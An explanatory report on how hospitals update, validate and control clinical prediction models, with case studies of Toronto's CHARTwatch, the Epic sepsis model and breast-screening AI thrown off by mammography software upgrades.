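# Updating clinical AI in hospitals: retraining, validation and physician control

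## Why hospital AI is updated and who controls the change

Many hospitals run prediction models, which use a patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to deteriorate, develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or be readmitted soon after discharge. Developers fit these models to the records of past patients, so a model can lose accuracy when the patients change, the laboratory buys new equipment or doctors start treating a disease differently. An update is any change to a model in use, to the score at which it alerts staff, to the data it receives or to the software around it. Updates can restore lost accuracy, but they can also introduce errors, change the number of alerts and make the model behave differently from what doctors and nurses have learned to expect.

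*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) reports that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive AI inside their electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Of the hospitals that used it, 80% had models from the company that supplied their record system, 52% had models from other companies and 50% had built some themselves. Most hospitals therefore depend on an outside company to write the updates for at least some of their models.

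### One risk score, from record to bedside

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto built its own model, CHARTwatch, for a general internal medicine ward with 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system works. Every hour, a script pulls the list of current patients from the hospital's databases, with their age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs. It trims impossible values (the historical records included a body temperature of 6,932 °C) and fills gaps with the last measurement on file. The model scores each six-hour window of a patient's stay for the risk of death or transfer to intensive care, compares the score with the patient's earlier ones, and places the patient in a high, medium or low risk group.

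When a result is high-risk, the system sends a message to the phones of the medical team and the charge nurse, who assigns the ward's nurses. The message links to a clinical pathway under which staff measure the patient's vital signs every four hours. Charge nurses also receive the risk groups by email twice a day and try to assign the sickest patients to more experienced nurses.

Almost every link in this chain changed. The team first ran a silent trial, in which the model received live patient data but the staff treating those patients didn't see its output. During the trial, the hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and the team had to rescale the new values. Early versions also used medication records and nurses' notes, but the database connections were unreliable, so the team dropped both inputs and reported no loss of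 performance. COVID-19 then spread the ward's patients across other units and created new care teams, so the software again had to locate the right patients and alert the right phones. In March 2022, after feedback that a few patients were triggering a great many alerts, the team silenced every alert after a patient's fifth. Of these four changes, only dropping the inputs altered the model itself, but a mistake in any of them would have affected staff.

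The team set the alert threshold, the score above which the system notifies staff, after talking with clinicians, who would accept about two false alerts for every true one. The team expected 40% of alerted patients to be true positives at the threshold it chose. In the first 19 months of use, 27% were, or nearly three false alerts for each true one.

CHARTWatch may well have saved lives. Unity Health Toronto, the hospital's parent network, reported 26% fewer unanticipated deaths after the ward adopted the tool, in *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024). According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the evaluation compared 13,649 general-medicine admissions before and after the launch, with 8,470 admissions to units without alerts as a check. The evaluation did not randomise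 patients, so other changes on the ward could explain part of the difference. The result also applies to the whole arrangement of model, messages, nurse assignments and pathway in use at the time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* states the general rule that evidence for one version of a model does not automatically carry over to a modified one.

### How the data shift

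Dataset shift is a difference between the data that developers built a model on and the data it now receives. Engineers often call it drift. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, sort it by which probability has moved, writing X for the model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts:

- In covariate shift the inputs change, so P(X) differs, while P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome given those inputs, stays the same. A hospital takes a model built on elderly patients and uses it on younger ones.
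- In label shift the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) differs, while P(X|Y) stays the same. During an outbreak many more patients have the disease, though each sick patient looks much as sick patients did before.
- In concept shift P(Y|X) itself changes. A new guideline redraws the definition of a disease, and the same blood results now lead to a different diagnosis.

Real events tend to mix types of drift. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) give the example of COVID-19 vaccination, which made the disease rarer and also changed how likely an infected person was to die. Their paper, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, sets out the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA. The troponin test in Toronto is a similar case. The review counts a new measurement method as a shift in the inputs,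 but if a given result now indicates a different amount of heart damage, its relation to the outcome has changed too.

The two kinds of shift need different remedies. After a shift in the inputs, an unchanged model may still rank patients correctly while many more of them cross the alert threshold, so the ward gets more alerts. A shift in the relation between inputs and outcome makes the predictions themselves worse, and the model needs an update. Staff cannot tell from a fall in accuracy which shift has happened. Rotalinti and colleagues advise manufacturers and clinicians to confirm the fall first, then look for changes in the patients or the measurements, and then review how staff define and record the outcome. They acknowledge that this process only ranks the likely causes.

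The group judges the severity of drift by its speed, size, cause and potential harm. Abrupt drift arrives within days or weeks, for instance when a hospital starts using a new diagnostic device, while gradual drift may take five to ten years as a population ages. A sudden, large drift in a triage tool may justify suspending the tool and notifying the authorities, whereas a slow, small one in a screening tool can wait for planned maintenance. The group gives no numerical limits because size has no common unit. It could mean a drop in accuracy or the number of patients who would now receive different care. Each manufacturer or hospital still has to set its own threshold for acting.

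### Reading a model's performance

Suppose two models score the same eight patients, three of whom later deteriorate. Model B ranks the patients in the same order as model A but predicts half the risk for each.

| Patient | Risk, model A | Risk, model B | Deteriorated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | Yes |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | Yes |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | No |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | No |
| 5 | 30% | 15% | Yes |
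| 6 | 20% | 10% | No |
| 7 | 10% | 5% | No |
| 8 | 10% | 5% | No |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Model A's risks add up to three expected deteriorations, and three occurred. Model B's add up to one and a half, so it is badly calibrated. (A fuller check would compare predictions with outcomes at each level of risk, which takes far more than eight patients.)

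The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of three patients who deteriorated with each of five who did not gives fifteen pairs. Both models order thirteen of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.87. In the other two pairs, patient 5, who deteriorated, scored below patients 3 and 4, who did not.

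At an alert threshold of 45%, model A flags patients 1, 2 and 3. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is two out of three, or 67%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, is four out of five, or 80%. Model B flags nobody, so its sensitivity is zero. Lowering model A's threshold to 25% would catch all three deteriorating patients, but it would also raise the number of alerts from three to five and reduce specificity to 60%.

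A hospital that watched only the AUROC would see no difference between the two models. Guan and colleagues explain that a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis will probably underestimate the risk in one where 20% do, even if it still ranks patients by risk well. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and found agreement that evaluators should check ranking and calibration together. Some of those papers describe poor ranking as the worse fault, since an update can fix calibration fairly easily.

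### Degrees of update

The smallest update changes the alert threshold but not the risk scores. The next smallest, recalibration, adjusts the predicted risks to match observed rates without relearning how the inputs relate to the outcome. Doubling model B's risks would be a crude example. According to *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, recalibration doesn't change how patients are ranked by risk, so it cannot improve a model's ability to tell them apart. Partial revision re-estimates the weight of some inputs, or adds or removes a few. Full retraining refits the whole model on newer or local data. Replacement brings in a different model, which may use other inputs and another algorithm.

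*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* applied a model of heart and lung complications after lung surgery to Chinese patients and updated it in three ways. The first update shifted only the baseline, which roughly halved every patient's predicted odds. The second also multiplied all the weights by a common factor of about 1.3. The third estimated every weight afresh. The AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, was 0.694 before any change, 0.695 after each of the first two updates and 0.703 after the third, a gain well inside the margin of error. Yet a surgeon used to the original model would have found the fully revised one very different. Open-chest surgery now lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it, and the weight of chronic kidney disease was ten times larger.

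Binuya and colleagues found broad agreement that recalibration is often enough when old and new patients differ little, and that revision makes sense when the inputs predict the outcome more or less strongly than before. Revision needs more patients, because a small sample can yield weights that reflect chance. They found advice on updating regression models but none on updating deep neural networks. Guan and colleagues warn that models that keep training on new data can suffer catastrophic forgetting, losing what they had learned about a rare condition or a small group of patients.

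The timing of updates is a separate choice. A locked model keeps the same parameters until somebody changes them, so the same inputs always give the same score, but its accuracy can still fall as the hospital changes. A periodically updated model has distinct versions, and a team can test each one before release. A continuously learning model adjusts itself as new cases arrive, usually giving recent cases more weight than earlier ones. Binuya and colleagues found no framework for validating such models. Without separate versions, a hospital can approve only the rule by which the model learns and the limits at which it must stop.

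Published reports of updates are rare. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, searched the literature from 2010 to the start of 2024 and found 56 models in clinical use, of which seven (13%) had been updated. Developers had recalibrated four and removed inputs from two, and the method for the seventh was not reported. All seven come from four publications, and the time between development and update is given for only one model (two years). Developers had checked calibration for only 32% of the 56 models when they built them. The true share of updated models is probably higher than 13%, since a paper written at launch cannot cover later maintenance and hospitals have little reason to publish routine fixes. The review also left out diagnostic models, which detect a disease already present.

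### Who holds which power

Physician control means clinicians' practical power to know which version of a model is running, overrule an output, suspend the tool, approve a change and reverse one. Different people usually hold these powers.

The treating clinician can overrule an output. The Toronto team told doctors and nurses to combine CHARTwatch with their own judgement. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* calls for explicit rules on overrides and, whenever an output materially affects care, a record of the software version and the clinician's interpretation. But an override applies to only one patient at a time, so ignoring a bad alert does not prevent the next one.

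The software's developer is the first to know which version is in use. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the hospital keep its own record of the deployed version, along with a log of changes. This is harder with closed models that run on a supplier's servers, because suppliers often do not disclose how they train and update them, according to *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*. Clinicians at the bedside may not see the version at all. The CHARTwatch message, for example, contains the patient's name and record number, the warning and a link, but no version number.

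The hospital's management or a committee normally decides whether to suspend a tool, because no single doctor can switch it off for a whole ward. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* treats the ability to suspend a system or roll it back as a condition of any update. Ward staff are best placed to notice a problem, but Rotalinti and colleagues note that emerging regulatory guidance puts the main duty to monitor drift on the manufacturer. A warning from the ward therefore has to reach management or the manufacturer before anyone acts on it.

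Suppliers and hospitals share the power to approve updates. The supplier decides what an update contains, sometimes under a change plan that a regulator has authorised in advance, and the hospital decides whether to use it, if the software allows that choice. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI named a dedicated committee as accountable for evaluating it, 60% department leaders and 41% IT staff, and 74% named more than one body. The question was about evaluation, so the answers do not show who could refuse an update. Only about half of the hospitals replied, typically through the chief information officer.

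Clinicians seem to have the most say where the hospital runs the model itself. In Toronto, the committee that refined the clinical pathway included the lead data scientist and physicians and nurses from general medicine, intensive care and palliative care. It met weekly at first and monthly later. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a Belgian hospital that hosts its own language models, systems that read and write text. The hospital first gives each change to a group of "champions", who try it in clinical work for a fixed period. It then releases the new version to everyone or rejects it, based on their feedback.

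Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. It depends on who still has a working copy, which is the supplier for a bought model and the hospital's own team for one built in-house. Even if a working copy exists, it may no longer suit the hospital. If the Toronto team had gone back to its code from before the troponin test changed, that code would have interpreted the new test's results on the old test's scale.

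## The Epic sepsis model: alerts suspended, then a new version

The Toronto team could rework CHARTwatch themselves, but hospitals that use the Epic Sepsis Model depend on its supplier, the electronic health record company Epic Systems, for changes. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as a penalised logistic regression. It multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and converted the total into a risk score between 0 and 100. The penalty keeps the weights small, so that chance patterns in the training data have less influence. The inputs included laboratory results, vital signs and antibiotic orders.

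The software recalculated every patient's score about every 15 minutes. When a score reached the threshold the hospital had chosen, an alert prompted staff to consider sepsis. Two emergency departments in Houston set the threshold at 6 and used an alert that interrupted staff. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the median alert there gave no lead time.

### Michigan switches off the alerts

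In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic sepsis model. Its clinical AI committee made the decision after nurses reported too many alerts. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), which a committee member co-wrote, the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Epic had fitted the model to patients from before COVID-19, and a fever in the spring of 2020 often had a different cause, which would make this a case of concept shift.

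The best count of the alerts cannot confirm Finlayson and colleagues' description of them as spurious. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) used the model's scores from four health systems, including Michigan, and counted an alert whenever a patient scored 6 or more, with at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients and generated 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients, 35% fewer, and generated 1,363 alerts a day, 43% more. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

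Part of that rise can be explained without any fault in the model, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the healthier patients were gone. If none of those missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a rate of 14%. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, comes from about 410 additional alerts a day. Those could be false alarms caused by COVID-19 fevers, or correct warnings about very sick people. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

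Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so they cannot say which explanation is right. They point out that even accurate alerts may have been little help, because many hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis. The case for suspending the alerts was fairly strong even without proof that the model had become less accurate, because nurses were being interrupted more often and the response an alert triggered might not suit the patient.

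The first version of the model was triggering alerts again by the time Michigan adopted a new version in November 2024.

### The first version before the pandemic

The model had problems before COVID-19. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 Michigan patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of these hospitalisations. The AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

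At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight to find one. The patients an alert could most plausibly have helped were those with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 of them, or one for every 38 hospitalisations flagged.

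Epic disputed the findings in a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. In its view, a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team willing to check many patients, while attending doctors and ward nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that the alerts would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

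The point about thresholds is partly fair, although 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but it would also have missed more than two-thirds of sepsis cases. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and a value of 0.63 means that every available threshold offered a poor trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

Later work suggests that the model also performs poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

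### Scores that arrive after the doctor's suspicion

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, the senior researcher on the 2021 validation, explains this in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and removed scores from after the clinician had intervened. Singh objected that Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, though he didn't think the company had made a mistake in its analysis.

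A sepsis model can appear to give early warning even when its score rises only after a doctor has begun treatment. Suppose a patient's score is 4 at 9:00 a.m. At 10:00, a doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture and prescribes antibiotics. The antibiotic order is one of the model's inputs, so at 10:15 the patient's score rises to 8 and triggers an alert for the condition the doctor already suspects. The patient meets the full criteria for sepsis at noon. An evaluator who counts every score before noon will credit the model with a warning almost two hours ahead. If the evaluator counts only scores before 10:00, when the doctor acted, the highest is 4, a score that many patients who never develop sepsis also reach.

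Michigan researchers measured the size of this effect on 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results for the same model under three cut-offs:

| Scores counted | Probability of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 87% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 62% |
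| Only scores before staff ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Some of the fall from 87% would probably occur with any model, because sepsis is easier to detect as it gets worse. But a blood culture is a sign that somebody already suspects an infection, and before that point the model ranked patients barely better than chance. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' suspicions. A hospital that tested an update on all scores, including those from after doctors suspected an infection, could easily approve a model that mostly reflects what its doctors already suspect.

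### What Epic changed

Epic started work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the critical validation appeared, and released it in August 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 requires both a suspected infection and signs of failing organs.

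STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents showing that Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use. Version 2 uses a different algorithm, gradient-boosted trees, which is a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Version 2 therefore replaces the original model, and hospitals that follow Epic's advice then retrain it.

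Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still had version 1. So three years after version 2's release, hospitals were still scoring many patients with a model that outside researchers had repeatedly found to be weak.

### Comparing the two versions

The 0.63 from 2021 is not comparable with a newer figure for version 2, because the studies define sepsis differently. Wong, Currey and colleagues avoided this problem by running both versions on the same 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems. They used Sepsis-3 for both and discarded every score from after the patient met the criteria. At each site, version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently.

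| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and threshold. It still did so when the researchers moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), and its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For patients it correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before any of those orders, depending on the site. This is good evidence that Epic had made the model less dependent on what doctors had already done.

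The comparison favours version 2 in one respect. Its alerts were live, so an alert could have led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 takes as proof of a suspected infection. The model would then have helped to create the cases it was credited with predicting. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but the effect is probably small, because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch and version 1 had already been triggering alerts in the same workflow. The study also cannot show whether either version, at any cut-off, would have detected sepsis in patients who never received a culture and antibiotics, because those patients do not count as cases.

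Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded from their test anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that window. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

All four health systems had trained version 2 on their own patients, so their results don't show how well it works without local training. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it without that training in a three-hospital system near Boston, where it ran silently so that it could not influence care. Their preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, covers 31,951 hospitalisations and reports two very different AUROCs for the same scores.

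The researchers calculated the first figure, 0.86, from one score per patient. For patients with sepsis they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This method is common, but it favors the model because it ignores false alarms raised earlier in the stay of patients who later developed sepsis. Most patients without sepsis also left within hours, so the model had little time to raise false alarms about them.

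For the second figure, the researchers checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with six under the first method. They then simulated muting, a popular remedy for alert fatigue that leaves the model itself unchanged. With a patient's alerts muted for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms were silencing later true alerts.

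The model did better on this stricter kind of test at hospitals that trained it locally. Wong, Currey and colleagues obtained 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. Local training may explain much of the difference, but the studies also combined their hourly results in different ways, and none of them compared the trained and untrained versions on the same patients. Even with the locally trained model, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours.

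Version 2's performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 patient encounters under three commonly used definitions. It performed best under Sepsis-3, the definition Epic had built it to predict. A hospital that tracks its sepsis care by another definition can expect weaker performance than the headline figures.

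### What Michigan could control

Michigan's clinicians could always overrule an individual alert, which only prompted them to consider sepsis. Suspending the alerts depended on nurses noticing and reporting the problem, and on the committee having the authority to act. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a similar division of work in general, in which frontline staff flag predictions that conflict with their judgement, and the committee investigates and tells them what it did about the report. At Michigan this worked within weeks, before anyone had published an independent test of the model at the hospital.

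Inspecting the model was harder. Epic said that its customers had "complete transparency", while the researchers who tested the model complained that it was opaque. Michigan had the scores and the patients' records, which are enough to measure how often a model is wrong but not to correct the weight it gives to a fever.

Hospitals could fix version 1 mostly by changing its alert threshold. Epic told Becker's that hospitals could tailor the model to their practice, but it added training on local data only in version 2. Raising the threshold in April 2020 would have reduced the number of alerts, but the model would still have scored fever as it had before the pandemic. It would also have missed more of the ordinary bacterial sepsis that the hospital was still treating. Switching the alerts off was safer, although patients lost whatever benefit the correct alerts had provided.

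The hospital had more say over the later update. Epic still chose the algorithm and the inputs, but the hospital could decide when to adopt version 2, train it on Michigan patients and set its own alert threshold. Local thresholds mattered because catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have had far fewer alerts and missed many more cases.

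A rollback would also have been easier after the switch, because version 1 was still calculating scores in the background and Michigan had current data on its performance. In April 2020, Michigan had no earlier version to go back to, because it was using the first one Epic had released.

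## Breast-screening AI after an X-ray machine's software changed

In the Grampian region of Scotland, a breast-screening AI began to pick out about three times as many women for further tests after the X-ray machines received new software. The AI itself had not changed, and neither had the women, whereas in Michigan the sepsis model stayed the same while its patients changed.

Every three years, the UK invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Two specialists, known as readers, examine each woman's images, and in Grampian a third settles disagreements. The service then recalls women with suspicious images for further tests.

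Researchers in Aberdeen tested how a commercial AI called Mia would perform in Grampian. Its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, ran it on the stored mammograms of 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019, without knowing which of them had cancer. Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1, and a score at or above a threshold means she should be recalled. The researchers compared the scores with the women's records. The study used past images, so Mia did not affect the women's care.

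### A jump at each machine

Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But it would have recalled 47.7% of them at Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.11, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Nobody had previously evaluated Mia on images from Grampian's type of machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, so Kheiron used a sample of local images to calculate a new threshold of 0.29.

At that threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped at four of the five machines, each at a different time. Information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

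| Monthly recall rate | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, threshold 0.29 | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

The timing is strong evidence that the upgrade was the cause. A change in the women attending is unlikely to have started at each machine on the day that machine was upgraded. The first reader's accuracy also held steady, so the new images were no harder for a person to interpret.

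### How image processing moves a score

An X-ray detector records more levels of brightness than the eye can distinguish. The machine's software compresses that range, adjusts the contrast and may sharpen the picture or reduce noise, as Goldring, Cooke and colleagues explain in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026). Each manufacturer has its own method and may revise it. Sharpening or blurring can make a tumour and a harmless cyst look more alike, or make ordinary tissue resemble the specks of calcium that sometimes indicate cancer.

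Screening AI usually works from these processed images. According to *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, this is largely because hospitals rarely keep the raw images for long. The processing is meant to help human readers, who seem to tolerate changes in it fairly well. In *Effect of image processing version on detection of non-calcification cancers* (2013), Warren, Cooke and colleagues found that the processing version did not significantly affect how radiologists judged cancers without calcium specks. An AI, by contrast, calculates its score from the pixel values, which a software upgrade can change even if the breast has not changed.

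A modest rise in scores can greatly increase recalls, because nearly all the women screened are healthy and many of them may score just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.29, and 100 of 1,000 women score above it while another 200 score between 0.19 and 0.29. If new software adds 0.10 to every score, the AI recalls 300 women instead of 100, although it still ranks them in the same order.

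### Setting a local threshold

To set a local threshold, a hospital needs images of women with and without cancer, taken with the machines and software it currently uses. Kheiron's first sample from Grampian included 200 women with confirmed cancer and 4,000 confirmed healthy by a clear screening three years later. It also included 8,000 women whose clear results had not yet been confirmed.

Such a sample is hardest to collect just after an upgrade. Grampian had so few cancers on version 1.8 images that the researchers had to send Kheiron images of 35 more from one machine. The company then set a threshold of 0.27 for version 1.7 images and 0.43 for version 1.8 images. A live service would have needed both thresholds while upgrading its machines, even with every machine using the same version of Mia.

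The researchers tested these thresholds on 45,444 screenings that Kheiron had not used to set them. The readers had found 303 cancers in these screenings.

| | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, out of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 |

With the new thresholds, Mia recalled about 16,000 fewer women but missed 21 cancers that it had caught with the preset threshold. It still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader. Kheiron recommends using Mia with human readers, who could reject some of those recalls.

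The right recall rate depends on how many extra recalls a service will accept to find another cancer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues set two explicit limits when they ran a silent trial of Google's screening AI at two London services, described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). The AI's recall rate could be at most two percentage points higher than the first reader's. The expected number of cases going to arbitration, where further readers settle the decision, had to stay below 2.5 times the usual number.

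The team had set the first threshold using images from around 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. After two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The first readers now recalled 4.7% at both services, so one service just met the target and the other missed it by more than three points. Recall rates also varied widely from week to week, so two weeks of data can reveal a large error but are a poor basis for fine-tuning the threshold.

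### Cancer outcomes arrive years later

Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate because they did not yet know which women had cancer. Screening finds some cancers immediately, but others are diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers) or only at the next screening three years later. In an earlier part of their research, the team followed 115,973 women for up to 39 months and counted 2,001 cancers, of which the original screening had found only 876. Google's AI flagged 91% of those 876 but only 54% of all 2,001.

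A check with short follow-up therefore makes an AI look more sensitive than it is. It also favours the radiologists, because a woman whose cancer they missed counts as healthy until somebody finds it. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025), Schurz, Solander and colleagues calculated that Swedish radiologists had a sensitivity of 93% with one year of follow-up and 54% with three. With three years of follow-up, the three AI systems they tested matched the radiologists, but with one or two years the systems appeared worse.

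Even cancers detected at screening accumulate slowly. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 such cancers, and the women in the Grampian evaluation had about 150 a year across all five machines. A service of that size could notice a tripled recall rate within weeks, but it would need a year or more to roughly check the AI against the cancers that readers had found, and over three years to learn about many of the cancers they had missed.

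### Equipment changes since the Scottish evaluation

More recent studies confirm that the problem also affects AI systems other than Mia. In the older images from Kelly and colleagues' study, Google's AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on the Selenia Dimensions, the type of machine used in Grampian, and 6.3% of those scanned on an older Hologic model.

Schurz and colleagues simulated what would happen if a hospital set its threshold using images from a different manufacturer's machines. When they applied thresholds from GE machines to Philips images, false positives rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the AI. Applying Philips thresholds to GE images reduced the number of cancers detected by 13% to 33%. This second error is more dangerous because it also reduces false positives, so a hospital watching only its recall rate could mistake it for an improvement. The researchers conclude that any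 change of screening equipment would require resetting the threshold.

These studies compare different machines, so neither repeats Grampian's comparison of the same machine before and after a software upgrade. They make the Grampian result more believable, but hospitals can't use them to predict how far or in which direction the next upgrade will move the scores.

### Whether a new threshold is enough

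Resetting the threshold can restore the number of women recalled, but they may not be the same women. Before the upgrade in this invented example, the AI recalls women who score at least 0.30. After it, all four women would score above that threshold, so the hospital raises the threshold to 0.50.

| Woman | Before upgrade | After upgrade, same order | After upgrade, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (has cancer) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
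| B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The AI recalls two women in every column, so the recall rate is always 50%. If the upgrade raised all scores equally, the AI still recalls A and B. If the upgrade changed the order of the women's scores, the AI recalls B and C and misses the cancer.

In the London trial, the AUROC was 0.98 on both the older and the newer images, despite years of changes in equipment and practice. This gives some reason to think that AI can still rank images with cancer above those without after such changes. But the newer images included only 73 cancers. All were found at that screening, so the result is little evidence of how well the AI ranks cancers that readers missed.

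In Switzerland, setting a separate threshold for each make of machine solved only part of the problem. Blum, Morant and colleagues ran a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026). The median score for cancers that the readers had found was 28 out of 100 on the Philips machines and about 75 on the Siemens and GE machines. With one threshold for all three makes, the AI caught 66% of cancers on the Philips machines. A separate threshold raised this to 77%, still well below the 88% on Siemens and 90% on GE.

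The researchers' choice of threshold may explain some of that gap. The AI flagged only 8% of the Philips images, and a lower threshold could have caught more cancers but with more false alarms. Also, only 35 cancers were imaged on the Philips machines, and the researchers tested the thresholds on the same images they had used to set them. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI's training included too few images from such machines, and they advise programmes to consider not using AI on a machine where it performs poorly.

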